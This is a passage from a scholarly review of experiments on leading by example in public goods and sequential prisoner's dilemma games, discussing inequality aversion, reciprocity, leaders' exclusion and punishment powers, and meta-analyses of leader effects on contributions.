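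The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published a model of inequality aversion in 1999, in which people dislike earning more than others as well as earning less. Potters and colleagues used a simplified version to work out when an example would succeed without any private information. In their version a player cares about

own earnings − β × (the amount by which she is ahead of the other player)

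where β lies between 0 and 1. If β is 0.3, being 10 pence ahead bothers her as much as losing 3 pence.

In the 30-pence game, if a follower contributes after seeing the leader contribute, both earn 60 pence. If he keeps his money, he earns 70 pence and the leader earns 30. Because he is 40 pence ahead, that outcome is worth 70 − 40β to him, so he does better by contributing when β is above 0.25.

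The same reasoning works for any sequential prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which the second player sees whether the first cooperated before choosing. Let R be what each player earns if both cooperate. If only the first mover cooperates, the second mover earns T and the first mover earns S. The second mover returns cooperation when

β > (T − R) / (T − S)

The numerator is what he gains by defecting, and the denominator is how far ahead of her defecting would put him. In the 30-pence game, the fraction is 10/40.

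In a public goods game, the threshold for β is 1 − MPCR. With four players and an MPCR of 0.4, a follower who sees the other three give everything will do the same only if his β is above 0.6. Followers must therefore be much more inequality-averse to cooperate in the standard leader experiment than in the Nottingham game.

### What changes when one player goes first

If the two players choose at the same time, inequality aversion may not help them. If one player expects the other to keep her money, contributing would leave him with 30 pence and her with 70. He would be poorer than if he kept his money, and also behind her, so he keeps it. Both keeping their money is therefore an equilibrium, however much they dislike being ahead. If each has a β above 0.25, both contributing is also an equilibrium, but each must trust the other to contribute.

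Letting one player go first removes the equilibrium in which nobody gives. The follower sees the leader's choice before making his own, and he matches a contribution if he cares enough about fairness (β above 0.25). A leader who knows this expects each player to get 60 pence if she contributes and 40 pence if she doesn't, so she contributes even if she is entirely selfish.

Moving in sequence can also increase cooperation when the same two people play repeatedly without a known last round. Even selfish players can then sustain cooperation, because each has future earnings to protect. Ghidoni and Suetens (2022), in *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games*, note that moving in sequence does not change the conditions under which mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium. In their experiment, it still raised cooperation by about 40 percentage points when the incentives to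 cooperate were intermediate, but made no difference when they were very weak or very strong.

With more than two players, a follower has to worry about the other followers as well. Eisenkopf and Kölpin modelled a group in which some members are free-riders and the rest are conditional cooperators, who also dislike being behind. The strength of that dislike is α, which is at least as large as β. Everyone gives either all or nothing. If the leader has given, a conditional cooperator contributes as long as the share of free-riders he expects among the others is below

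(MPCR + β − 1) / (α + β) × (N − 1) / (N − 2)

Without a leader, the second fraction drops out and the limit is lower. Suppose that α and β are both 0.8 in a group of four with an MPCR of 0.4. Conditional cooperators who choose at the same time tolerate up to 12.5% free-riders. If a leader has already contributed, they tolerate up to 18.75%, because they know that one member of the group is not a free-rider. They contribute nothing if the leader hasn't contributed.

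Even with α and β close to 1, the conditional cooperators in the model would stop giving if they expected more than 30% free-riders, which is about the share Fischbacher and colleagues found among their students. The model probably makes the leader's task look harder than it is, since real followers can respond to a generous leader by giving part of their tokens.

### Repaying an outcome or an intention

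Inequality aversion depends only on how much each person ends up with. In another kind of theory, which Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger developed for sequential games in 2004, people repay kind intentions. The two theories make different predictions if a coin toss, rather than the leader's choice, puts the leader's 40 pence into the project. An inequality-averse follower would still match it, because otherwise he would end up 40 pence ahead, but a follower who repays intentions would see no kindness to repay.

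In the second kind of theory, the leader's expectations also matter. If she expects the follower to keep his money, she expects her contribution to raise his earnings from 40 pence to 70 and cut her own to 30. If she expects him to match it, she expects both of them to earn 60. Her contribution is kinder in the first case, although the follower sees the same contribution in both. A follower who thinks the leader is giving to profit from his response may feel he owes her less.

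Second movers in the Wisconsin experiments tolerated an unequal split in one game but not the same split in another. Final earnings alone can't easily explain this, which suggests that intentions matter. The standard leader experiment cannot separate concern for intentions from concern for final earnings, because a follower who keeps his tokens after a large contribution both ends up ahead of the leader and fails to return a kindness. Eisenkopf and Kölpin suggest varying the leader's options so that the same contribution would look kind in one version of the game and unkind in another. They knew of no study of this game that had done so in enough detail.

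Dhaene and Bouckaert (2007), in *Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games*, tested Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory by asking players what they expected of each other. Second movers behaved as the theory predicts. About 80% of first movers made choices that maximized their expected earnings, fitted the theory, or did both. Almost all of the rest were kinder than the theory allows. Inequality aversion could also explain the second movers' behaviour, because both theories predict that some people will return cooperation and will not cooperate after a defection.

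### How strong the response must be

A leader who wants only to earn money does not need to know why followers respond, only how strongly. In the standard game she breaks even at a matching rate of one half, and the same reasoning gives the rate for other groups and returns. One more token costs her 1 − MPCR after her own share of the return. If each of the N − 1 followers adds m tokens in response, she gets back MPCR × m × (N − 1). She breaks even when the two are equal:

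m = (1 − MPCR) / (MPCR × (N − 1))

| Players | MPCR | Break-even matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | just above 0.25 | almost 1 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1/6 |

The rate is an average over followers. In a group of four with an MPCR of 0.4, the leader breaks even if one follower matches her fully, another adds half a token for each of hers and the third never responds. In a larger group with the same MPCR, she needs a lower average response because more people respond to each token she contributes. When the MPCR is near its lower bound of 1/N, the project creates almost no surplus, and followers must match nearly every token for her to avoid a loss.

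In a two-player game where people give all or nothing, the matching rate is the increase in the follower's chance of contributing. A leader in the 30-pence game who breaks even on average is still gambling, because she gets 60 pence if he matches her and 30 if he does not, when she could have had 40 for certain. If she also dislikes being behind, with an α of 0.5, the outcome in which she earns 30 and he earns 70 is worth only 10 pence to her, so she needs a 60% rather than a 33% chance that he will match her.

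### Evidence from two-player games

The sequential prisoner's dilemma is the cleanest test of whether people repay cooperation. The second mover knows the payoffs and the first mover's choice, so he has nothing to infer, and there is no third player whose behaviour he must consider. If the two will not meet again, he also has no future earnings to protect by cooperating.

Clark and Sefton (2001), in *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran the game with participants in Britain and the United States. Each person played ten times, always with someone new. At one setting, equivalent to a public goods game with an MPCR of 0.8, second movers cooperated 37% of the time after the first mover had cooperated and 3% of the time after she had defected. The first mover's choice affected their behaviour more than anything else Clark and Sefton examined, including the payoffs, the country and the player's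 gender. Generosity alone can't explain most of this cooperation, because generous people would also have cooperated after a defection.

Second movers responded strongly enough for first movers to gain, on average, by cooperating. Suppose each player starts with 10 points and can contribute them to give both players 8. A first mover who cooperates loses 2 points but raises the second mover's chance of cooperating by 34 percentage points, which is worth an average of 2.7 points to the first mover. Yet only 32% of first movers cooperated. The gain was small, and a first mover risked ending up with 8 points instead of 10.

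Cooperation fell as people gained experience. Reciprocation also fell when it cost more. Significantly fewer second movers returned cooperation when Clark and Sefton doubled T, the second mover's earnings from defecting on a cooperator. In the 10-point example, doubling T from 18 to 36 raises the required β from 0.2 to about 0.71. Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022) point out in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* that, with T doubled, the two players earned the most in total when the second mover defected. Some second movers may therefore have defected because it made the pair richer.

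### Why some people do not lead

Leaders have to guess how others will respond, and they seem to guess partly by asking what they would do themselves. In *Preferences and beliefs in a sequential social dilemma* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2014), each participant played both roles. People who cooperate as second movers tend to cooperate as first movers too. This is a little surprising if inequality aversion explains their second moves, because someone who dislikes unequal outcomes has more to fear from a partner who takes the money.

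Blanco and colleagues found that beliefs explain most of the link between people's first and second moves. Participants who would return cooperation themselves expected more of the others to do the same, and most participants made the best first move given what they believed. When the experimenters told first movers how often second movers cooperated, a person's own second move still helped to predict their first. Some people therefore seem to lead partly because they like cooperating, and others refuse to lead even when they know how often second movers cooperate.

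A leader's expectations may therefore depend more on how cooperative she is than on how cooperative her followers are. A selfish person who would profit from leading may not try it because she assumes everyone else is selfish too. A cooperative person may lead a group that will not follow her.

The sequential game also lets researchers compare theories of why people cooperate. *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma* (Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2020) tested six of them, each stated as a formula for what a person values. Every participant chose a first move and a reply to each possible first move, and said what she expected other second movers to do. The paper found clear differences in how much of the behaviour the theories explained, even after allowing for more flexible formulas' better fit to any data. We can therefore be much surer that some followers return cooperation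 than of why they do it.

### Reciprocation depends on what it costs

Inequality aversion implies that the number of conditional cooperators in a group changes with the payoffs, so a leader could not count them once and know what to expect in every game. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2024), in *Social preferences and the variability of conditional cooperation*, tested this by having the same people play eight versions of the sequential game. Excluding dropouts, the online experiment had 106 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and 143 Nottingham students. Nobody learned any results until the end, so the outcome of one game could not affect how people played the next.

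Mutual cooperation always paid each player 500 points. In four of the games mutual defection paid 400, and only the payoffs from defecting on a cooperator varied. The third column shows the result of applying the inequality-aversion formula to those payoffs, and the last two columns give the share of people who cooperated after cooperation and defected after defection.

| Second mover earns by defecting | First mover is left with | β needed to cooperate | Online workers | Students |
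|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 40 | 0.18 | 48% | 48% |
| 600 | 180 | 0.24 | 44% | 36% |
| 800 | 40 | 0.39 | 35% | 38% |
| 800 | 180 | 0.48 | 27% | 32% |

Second movers returned cooperation more often when defecting gained them less and when it hurt the first mover more. The other four games, in which mutual defection paid 200, showed the same patterns. The evidence is stronger for the effect of the second mover's gain. In pairwise comparisons of the games, changing that gain had a statistically significant effect in five of eight cases, and changing the first mover's loss did in one of eight. However, regressions that combined the games gave stronger evidence than these comparisons that the first mover's loss mattered.

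More than 70% of participants changed their strategy at least once. Only 13% of the online workers and 10% of the students were conditional cooperators in all eight games, while 13% and 19% respectively always defected, whatever the first mover did. So for most of a leader's potential followers, the decision to follow may depend on how much it costs them.

Random mistakes could produce some of this pattern, because a selfish person may be more careless when a mistake costs him 100 points than when it costs 300. Baader and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 97 students played 64 games as second movers and chose only how to respond to cooperation. In 16 of the games they earned more by cooperating, so a selfish person would not defect every time. Six per cent always cooperated and 12% always did whatever paid them more. For most of the others, Baader and colleagues could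 estimate how erratic each person was and how much weight they gave to the first mover's earnings. Two thirds of all second movers gave those earnings a significantly positive weight, so carelessness can't explain all of the cooperation.

Thöni and Volk's 2018 review of 17 public goods experiments seems to conflict with these results, since it found similar shares of conditional cooperators despite differences in MPCR and group size. But it compared different people in different experiments, which makes a moderate effect of the payoffs harder to detect than when the same person plays every version.

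A leader also has to consider what she would earn if nobody cooperated. If second movers never cooperate after a defection, she breaks even in these games when the chance that cooperation is returned equals

(P − S) / (R − S)

where P is what each player earns if both defect. With P at 400 and S at 180, she needs a 69% chance, more than these second movers offered her. With P at 200 and S at 90, she needs only 27%. The formula for the second mover's β does not contain P at all. A follower may thus be equally willing to reciprocate in two projects, while leading pays in one and not in the other, because the leader in the second already earns nearly as much without cooperation.

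### When the leader gives nothing

Reciprocity can also reduce what followers give. In the 30-pence game, followers contributed less often when they could see the leader's choice, because most leaders kept their money and followers who saw this kept theirs. Potters and colleagues cite an earlier gift-exchange experiment by van der Heijden and others that had a similar result.

This is a serious objection to the claim that visible leaders always help, but it does not show that reciprocity is too weak to support leadership. A leader's incentive to give depends on how much more often followers give after she contributes than after she keeps her money. If they gave just as often either way, she could free-ride on them, so their refusal to give when she doesn't is part of what makes contributing profitable for her.

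Reciprocity raises total contributions only if enough leaders contribute. In the 30-pence game with hidden choices, 16% of leaders and 27% of followers contributed, or 43 contributions per 100 pairs. With visible choices, every three contributions by leaders led to one more by followers. If that rate had held, about 32% of leaders would have had to contribute to match the hidden-choice total, and 27% did. The groups were therefore fairly close to the point where visible choices would have raised the total. Followers, however, would still have contributed less than they did with hidden choices unless about 80% of leaders had contributed.

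Calling the followers' refusal a punishment also overstates what happened at 30 pence, where keeping the money earned them 10 pence more. Some followers who contributed without seeing the leader's choice probably hoped that she had contributed too, and they would have lost that hope if they had seen that she had not. A few followers did pay to punish at 60 pence. Leaders kept their money in 10 of the 140 games with visible choices at that amount, and in four of those 10 the follower did the same. By refusing, each of these followers gave up 20 pence, earning 40 instead of 60, and reduced the leader's earnings by 60.

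## The view that an example needs the power to exclude, punish or reward

When a follower keeps his tokens, a leader with no special power can respond only by giving less in the next round. That lowers every follower's income by the same amount, whether or not he contributed. On the view that an example needs power behind it, a leader must be able to exclude, punish or reward one member without hurting the rest.

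Suppose a leader gives 20 tokens in every round of the standard game, and her three followers are conditional cooperators who match the average of the other members. All four end up giving 20. If one follower is instead a free-rider who gives nothing, the other two settle at 10 tokens each, because the average of 20, 0 and 10 is 10. The group's total falls from 80 tokens to 40. Half of that loss comes from the two followers who were willing to give, and in Eisenkopf and Kölpin's model they might give nothing at all. The leader earns 16 points, 4 fewer than if nobody had contributed.

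Now suppose she can exclude the free-rider from the group. The two remaining followers go back to contributing 20 tokens each, and she earns 24 points. The free-rider earns 20 points outside the group, compared with 36 inside it, so he has a reason to contribute when he returns. The threat alone may also help, since conditional cooperators have less reason to hold back if they expect the leader to exclude free-riders.

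### Leaders who could exclude a member

Güth, Levati and colleagues (2007) tested exclusion in *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*. Their players stayed in the same groups of four for 16 rounds and received 25 tokens a round, with an MPCR of 0.4. Some groups had no leader, some had a leader who could only set an example, and some had a leader who could also exclude people. Whether the leader's role stayed with one person or rotated made no significant difference to contributions.

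*The dos and don'ts of leadership in sequential public goods experiments* (Rivas and Sutter, 2008) reprints the instructions for groups in which one leader held the power to exclude throughout. At the end of each round, she saw what every follower had given and could exclude one of them from the next round. The excluded member still received his 25 tokens but got nothing from the project, and he rejoined the group a round later.

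Members gave 40% of their endowment on average without a leader, 52% with a fixed leader who had no power, and 83% with a fixed leader who could exclude someone. Contributions fell over time in the leaderless groups but stayed high for all 16 rounds under leaders with exclusion power. Gürerk, Lauer and Scheuermann (2018) note in *Leadership with Individual Rewards and Punishments* that the effect of leaders without power was only marginally significant (p = 0.08).

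Leaders did not often exclude anyone. The observation counts in Rivas and Sutter's regressions imply 27 exclusions out of 210 opportunities, or about two per group over the 16 rounds. Leaders were more likely to exclude a follower the further the follower's contribution fell below their own. Members who returned after a round of exclusion contributed an estimated 2 tokens more than they otherwise would have, though the estimate is imprecise.

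Exclusion is a mild penalty for a selfish player. If everyone else gives 25 tokens, he earns 40 by doing the same and 55 by giving nothing. If the leader then excludes him for one round, he earns 25. He makes 80 over the two rounds, the same as if he had cooperated in both. He would therefore free-ride if he saw any chance of escaping exclusion, and there is such a chance when two people free-ride, because the leader can exclude only one at a time. Since contributions reached 83%, followers were probably responding to more than this calculation. Some may have disliked being shut out, and others may have given because they trusted the threat to keep everyone else giving.

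Members earned more under a leader with exclusion power than without a leader, even though their groups lost members for some rounds. If groups of three gave at the same rate as groups of four, the averages imply earnings of about 36 tokens per member per round, compared with 31 without a leader.

### Voting on the leader

After round 16, the players could decide for themselves whether to have a leader. They voted in round 17 and again in round 21, each time for the next four rounds. All four members, including the leader, had to agree. If anyone refused, everyone contributed at the same time and nobody could exclude anyone.

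Güth and colleagues report that only a minority of groups across the whole experiment voted a leader in, even though groups with leaders did much better. Fixed leaders with exclusion power were more successful in the votes. Of their 14 groups, 8 kept the leader the first time and 9 the second, while 3 refused both times.

The unanimity rule makes leaders look less popular than they probably were. If each member has an independent 80% chance of voting yes, all four agree only 41% of the time.

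Groups that refused a leader with exclusion power in both votes had contributed the least in the first 16 rounds. Rivas and Sutter attribute the refusals to bad experiences with leaders. The groups that kept their leader were already more cooperative, so their higher contributions after the vote do not show how much the leader was still raising contributions.

### When members have different amounts to give

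In a later experiment by three of the same economists, giving the leader exclusion power did not raise contributions significantly. Levati, Sutter and van der Heijden (2007), in *Leading by Example in a Public Goods Experiment with Heterogeneity*, gave group members unequal endowments. A leader raised average contributions, but by less than in groups with equal endowments, and had almost no effect when the players did not know how the endowments were distributed.

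A likely explanation is that a contribution no longer shows how cooperative someone is. Giving 10 tokens is a large sacrifice for a member who received 10 but a small one for a member who received 40. If members don't know what the others received, followers can't tell whether the leader's example is generous, and the leader can't tell which followers are free-riding. Even when they do know, they may disagree about whether richer members should give the same number of tokens or the same share. Exclusion may therefore work best where members agree on what a fair contribution is and can see who gives less.

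Exclusion also requires a project whose benefits the leader can withhold. A country that cuts its emissions first can't exclude its neighbours from a cooler climate, and an AI developer can't stop a rival from benefiting from any trust in the industry that the developer's caution earns.

### Leaders who could punish or reward

Gürerk, Lauer and Scheuermann gave leaders the power to take money from individual followers or add to their earnings. They put 288 participants in Aachen into 72 groups of four, which played 20 rounds with the same endowment and MPCR as Gächter and Renner's groups. In half of the groups, a leader drawn at random contributed first, while in the rest everyone contributed at the same time.

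A third of the groups had no sanctions. In another third, players could spend points to punish others after seeing the contributions, and in the rest they could spend points to reward them. Each point spent lowered or raised the recipient's earnings by 3. In groups with a leader, only she could punish or reward, and she received 20 extra points a round to do so. In groups without one, each member received 5 extra points. Players kept any points they did not spend.

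The table shows the average contribution out of 20 tokens.

| Order of play | No sanctions | Rewards | Punishments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader first | 9.8 | 14.5 | 13.8 |
| All at once | 11.3 | 15.9 | 16.9 |

Groups whose leader could reward or punish gave 4 to 5 tokens more than groups whose leader could do neither. Under leaders without power, contributions fell from 12.2 tokens in the first ten rounds to 7.3 in the last ten. They fell less under leaders who could reward, from 15.3 to 13.6, and averaged 13.8 in both halves under leaders who could punish.

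Rewards were less effective in Rivas and Sutter's experiment. Leaders could give one follower 10 tokens, which cost the leader and the other two followers 2 tokens each. Members gave 57% of their endowment, not significantly more than groups gave under leaders with no power. Followers who received a reward gave more in the next round, but leaders gave fewer rewards as the game went on, and contributions fell.

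Leaders seem to prefer rewards until they see contributions fall. In *Motivating Teammates* (2009), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had 20 leaders choose between rewarding and punishing, with each choice lasting ten rounds. According to their summary, 19 began with rewards. By the third choice, most had switched to punishment, which produced higher contributions. Because the leaders chose for themselves, some of the difference in contributions may reflect the kind of leader who switched.

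### Whether the example still matters once a leader has power

Power can make an example more effective. In Güth and colleagues' experiment, leaders who moved first achieved much more when they could exclude a member, and Eichenseer's meta-analysis also finds that sanctions strengthen leadership. Whether the example adds anything to the power is a separate question, because a group might do just as well if the same person held the same power but contributed at the same time as everyone else.

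Güth and colleagues' experiment can't settle this, because it had no such groups:

| Order of play | Nobody can exclude | One member can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 40% | no data |
| One member first | 52% | 83% |

No groups were tested with a leader who could exclude people but set no example. If such groups would also have given 83%, the leader's example added nothing once she could exclude people. If they would have given 50%, most of the increase came from combining the example with the power to exclude.

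Gürerk and colleagues conclude from the Aachen experiment that an example adds nothing to the effect of rewards or punishments. Groups with leaders gave slightly less than those without in all three comparisons, though none of the differences was statistically significant. But among the groups with sanctions, those with a leader had one member who both went first and held all the power to sanction. If giving one member all that power lowered contributions, it could have hidden a benefit from her example.

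Experiments in which everyone contributes at the same time can isolate the effect of concentrating the power. Gürerk and colleagues review several. Neither *Constraining free riding in public goods games* (O'Gorman, Henrich and Van Vugt, 2009) nor *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise* (Fischer, Grechenig and Meier, 2016) found that a single punisher raised contributions above the level under peer punishment, although the 2016 result applies to groups that could see contributions accurately. *The Dynamics of Prosocial Leadership* (Harrell and Simpson, 2016) likewise found no significant difference. Groups gave more under leaders who cared about others' earnings than under leaders who cared mainly about their own, but no more than groups in which everyone could punish.

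If giving the power to one person makes little difference, doing so probably did not hide a large benefit from the leader's example in Aachen. But this inference combines results from different experiments, and the Aachen comparison had only 12 groups of each kind. A direct test would keep the power with one person and change only whether she contributes first.

Followers in Aachen also seem to have paid less attention to the example when the leader had other ways to influence them. The average correlation between leaders' and followers' contributions was 0.75 without sanctions, 0.50 when leaders could punish and 0.21 when they could reward. The leader's contribution still had a statistically significant effect in all three cases.

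Leaders who could give rewards also set a less generous example. They contributed 13.1 tokens on average while their followers contributed 15.0, whereas leaders usually contribute more than followers. These leaders spent about half of their 20 extra points on rewards and tended to give the largest ones to followers who had contributed more than the leader, so followers had a reason to do so.

Giving and power may reinforce each other when players must earn power by giving. Grieco, Faillo and Zarri's *Enforcing cooperation in public goods games* (2017), an experiment that Gürerk and colleagues also review, compared several ways of choosing a single punisher. A punisher drawn at random did no better than peer punishment, but groups gave significantly more when the round's highest contributor could punish. Members may have accepted punishment more readily from someone who had given the most.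 They may also have given more to win the power or keep it from someone else.

### What the power costs

Punishment uses up part of the gain it produces. In Aachen, members of groups with a leader earned an average of 25.9 points a round from the contribution stage when there were no sanctions and 28.3 when the leader could punish. But leaders spent 1.6 points a round on punishment, which took another 4.8 in total from their followers. Spread over the four group members, these losses come to 1.6 points each, two thirds of the gain. Followers ended up with an average of 26.9 points, compared with 26.3 under a leader who could not punish.

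Peer punishment was similarly wasteful, but its cost fell in many groups because members punished in the early rounds and stopped once everyone gave 20 tokens. A short experiment can therefore make punishment look more expensive than it would be in a group that lasts.

Groups with rewards earned far more, but their earnings are a poor measure of cooperation because each point a leader gave away became 3 points for the follower. A leader would have made the group richer even by rewarding people at random.

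Excluding someone who would have contributed lowers the group's earnings, even though exclusion destroys nothing directly. If all four players in Güth and colleagues' experiment give 25 tokens each, they earn 160 in total. If one is excluded, the other three earn 30 each and he keeps his 25, for a total of 115. Excluding someone who would have given nothing doesn't reduce the others' earnings. A leader therefore has to predict what a member will do next from his past contributions alone. Rivas and Sutter also found a few cases in which low contributors punished high contributors.

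In Aachen, about 13% of peer punishments fell on someone who had given more than the punisher, compared with 3% of leaders' punishments. Retaliation may explain part of the gap, because peers could retaliate for an earlier punishment, whereas followers could not retaliate against a leader. *Group leaders establish cooperative norms that persist in subsequent interactions* argues more generally that a single punisher can reduce the cost of punishing and avoids both retaliation and the problem of coordinating several punishers. Each punishment point from a leader also raised the recipient's next contribution by an estimated 1.17 tokens, compared with 0.35 for a point from a peer.

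The same lack of retaliation leaves followers with little protection from a leader who uses her power badly. This concern also applies outside the student laboratory. In *Leader Punishment and Cooperation in Groups* (2015), Kosfeld and Rustagi studied leaders of groups that manage forests in Ethiopia and found that some punished badly.

A leader can also use power to enrich herself, especially if she controls the group's money. *Team Incentives and Leadership* (Drouvelis, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) compared teams that shared their output equally with teams whose leader decided how to divide it. Output was higher when the leader decided, but she and the other members earned very different amounts. In Aachen, leaders who could punish earned 45.8 points a round and their followers 26.9, but almost all of that gap came from the 20 extra points the experimenters gave each leader, most of which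 she kept.

Group members may not tolerate a powerful leader even when she cooperates. Van Leeuwen, Ramalingam and colleagues (2015) had groups of five play on a network in which some players had authority to allocate everyone's contributions. Those players often cooperated more than players without authority. But when members could exclude one another, the others quickly excluded those with authority.

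## Whether a leader raises the group's total contributions

The standard experiment helps to choose between the four views because its appointed leader has no power and no private information. If everyone is selfish, or if an example works only as a signal, she should not change the total. If an example needs power behind it, she should change the total only a little. If followers reciprocate, the total should rise, as long as leaders give enough for followers to have something to return.

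Individual experiments have given conflicting results. Eichenseer (2019), in *Leadership in Social Dilemmas*, found eleven laboratory studies that compared groups under an appointed leader with groups playing the simultaneous game. Six reported a significant rise in contributions, four reported no significant difference and one reported a significant fall. Most of these studies had about a dozen groups with a leader and a dozen without, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect.

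### The pooled data

Eisenkopf and Kölpin avoided this problem by collecting the raw data. In early 2020 they searched research databases and found 251 results. After screening these and following up their references, they had 33 studies, and a request to a mailing list of experimental economists added 15 more, some of them unpublished. Twenty studies met their criteria, which were that they used the standard game with a randomly chosen leader and groups that stayed together. They obtained full data for 14 of these, ten of which came from Germany. Eleven of the 14 also included the simultaneous game, with 179 leaderless groups and 190 groups with a leader.

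Members of leaderless groups gave 38% of their endowment on average, and members of groups with a leader gave 51%. The 51% average covers all 14 studies and doesn't change when the three studies without leaderless groups are excluded. In the regressions, a leader raised contributions by 13 percentage points before any adjustment. The estimate was 11 points after adjusting for features such as group size and MPCR, and also 11 points when Eisenkopf and Kölpin compared only groups within the same study. The margin of error for the within-study estimate is about 6 to 16 points.

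Leaders and followers both gave more than members of leaderless groups. In the eleven studies with a comparison, leaders gave about 60% and followers about 48%, compared with about 38% in leaderless groups. In a group of four, the leader's extra giving would account for 5 or 6 points of the rise in the average contribution, and the followers' for 7 or 8. If seeing a first contribution mainly made others feel they could give less, followers should have given less than 38%.

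Everyone knew the MPCR, so followers learned nothing about the project from the leader, but they may have learned something about the other people in the group. Eisenkopf and Kölpin suggest that a follower who sees a stranger contribute may conclude that cooperative people are more common than he had thought. He might then give more because he expects more from the other followers, even if he feels no obligation to the leader.

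### The spread of results

Results vary widely around the pooled average. Besides experiments described in earlier sections, the eleven studies include Dannenberg's from 2015, one by Sahin, Eckel and Komai from the same year, and a 2011 experiment by Rivas and Sutter. Three more are Eisenkopf's own: one he ran alone in 2020, one with Walter in 2021, and one with Kölpin in 2021 that used groups of three and groups of six. The table shows average contributions as a percentage of the endowment.

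| Experiment | Players | MPCR | Without a leader | With a leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenkopf | 3 | 0.5 | 30% | 61% |
| Eisenkopf and Walter | 3 | 0.5 | 24% | 50% |
| Moxnes and van der Heijden | 5 | 0.4 | 14% | 37% |
| Dannenberg | 4 | 0.4 | 35% | 52% |
| Eisenkopf and Kölpin, small groups | 3 | 0.5 | 38% | 52% |
| Güth and colleagues | 4 | 0.4 | 40% | 52% |
| Yu and Kocher | 4 | 0.4 or 0.8 | 36% | 43% |
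| Sahin and colleagues | 6 | 0.2 | 68% | 73% |
| Gächter and Renner | 4 | 0.4 | 51% | 48% |
| Eisenkopf and Kölpin, large groups | 6 | 0.5 | 77% | 73% |
| Rivas and Sutter | 4 | 0.4 | 40% | 35% |
| Gürerk and colleagues | 4 | 0.4 | 56% | 49% |

In four of the twelve comparisons, groups with a leader gave less than groups without one. None of the four is strong evidence that leaders reduce contributions. Groups within each experiment differed so much that the margin of error is around 20 points either way, and all four results are compatible with a true increase of 11 points. Eichenseer lists one of the four, by Rivas and Sutter, as a significant fall, but going by the group averages, its 5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

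Much of the disagreement between experiments comes from differences in how much the leaderless groups gave. In six of the twelve comparisons, groups with a leader gave between 48% and 52%, while leaderless groups gave between 24% and 56%. For example, groups with a leader gave about as much in Gächter and Renner's experiment as in Eisenkopf and Walter's, but Gächter and Renner's leaderless groups gave twice as much as Eisenkopf and Walter's.

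This could mean that a leader helps most where people would otherwise give little. But chance would produce a similar pattern. If the leaderless groups in one experiment happen to be unusually generous, the leader will look ineffective even though she had the same effect as elsewhere.

The table's figure for Moxnes and van der Heijden's *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment* also needs correcting, because it includes the leaders. The experimenters restricted what leaders could choose, and leaders gave 85% with hardly any variation. Followers' contributions rose from 14% to 25%, about half the rise in the table. The experiment is better evidence of how people respond to a generous example than of what happens when a randomly chosen person sets the example.

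### Dependence on one group of experiments

Eisenkopf's three studies supply 164 of the 369 groups and include the two largest effects. The other groups average about 42% without a leader and 48% with one, so excluding the three studies reduces the gap from 13 points to between 6 and 7. Eisenkopf and Kölpin checked how their results changed when they left out one study at a time, but that can't show how much the results depend on the three together.

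Leaving out a single study, Eisenkopf and Walter's, lowers the estimated effect of a fixed leader in the tenth round from about 13 points to about 9. Without that study, there is also no clear evidence that the leader's advantage grows as the game goes on.

The same study also affects the finding that group members' contributions are closer together when there is a leader. A leader who gives conditional cooperators a common reference point should have this effect. In the full data, the standard deviation within a group was only 2 to 3 percentage points lower with a leader. Without Eisenkopf and Walter's groups, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

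The number of independent groups is also somewhat below 369. Rivas and Sutter took their 14 leaderless groups from Güth and colleagues' experiment, so those groups seem to appear twice in the pooled data. Moxnes and van der Heijden's twelve groups played both with and without a leader, so each is counted once in each condition. Removing the 14 duplicates hardly changes the leaderless average, but the margin of error should be a little wider than the one in the regressions.

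Eichenseer's meta-analysis is a useful check because the 2019 version includes none of Eisenkopf's experiments. It covers nine studies, seven of which Eisenkopf and Kölpin also used. For each study, Eichenseer divided the difference between average contributions with and without a leader by the standard deviation. He then combined the nine results, rather than merging the players' individual decisions into one dataset. For Moxnes and van der Heijden's experiment, he counted only followers' contributions. Two of the studies used the same leaderless groups, so he split those groups between them.

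The combined effect was 0.377 standard deviations, which would be unlikely if leaders made no difference (p = 0.009). If groups vary about as much as they do in Eisenkopf and Kölpin's data, this equals 9 or 10 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 2 to 17. The nine results varied little more than expected by chance. Eichenseer's tests gave no sign that failed experiments had gone unpublished, though he notes that such tests can miss a lot with only nine studies.

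A rise of 5 to 10 points therefore seems a safer estimate than 13. If each member has 20 tokens, that is one or two extra tokens each. The published version of Eichenseer's review (2023) also found that leaders raised contributions significantly.

### How closely followers match the leader

The 2023 review found that followers contributed about 79% as much as the leader. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's averages of 48% for followers and 60% for leaders give almost the same ratio. Their regressions instead estimate how much more followers give when the leader gives more, which was about 0.7 tokens for each extra token from the leader. This is well above the 0.5 tokens that a leader needs to break even in a group of four with an MPCR of 0.4.

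That figure probably overstates the leader's influence. Leaders were chosen at random, but they decided how much to give, and after the first round they knew how their followers had behaved. Suppose everyone in half the groups likes to give 15 tokens, everyone in the other half likes to give 5, and nobody pays attention to the leader. Followers would still give more in groups where the leader gave more, and the regression would show them matching the leader's contribution token for token.

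Real leaders adjust to their followers. Eisenkopf and Kölpin cite work by Gächter and Renner and by Teyssier in which leaders gave almost exactly what they expected their followers to give. Part of the 0.7 may therefore come from leaders following the group. The first round alone could give a cleaner estimate, because the leader knows nothing yet about her particular followers.

The strategy method also avoids the problem, because the leader's actual choice plays no part in it. Eichenseer compared the average responses in three studies that used it with what a leader would need to break even:

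| Study | Players | MPCR | Break-even matching rate | Followers' average response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frackenpohl and colleagues, 2016 | 4 | 0.4 | 1/2 | About break-even |
| Cartwright and Lovett, 2014 | 4 | 0.4 | 1/2 | Too weak |
| Cartwright and Lovett, 2014 | 4 | 0.8 | 1/12 | Strong enough |
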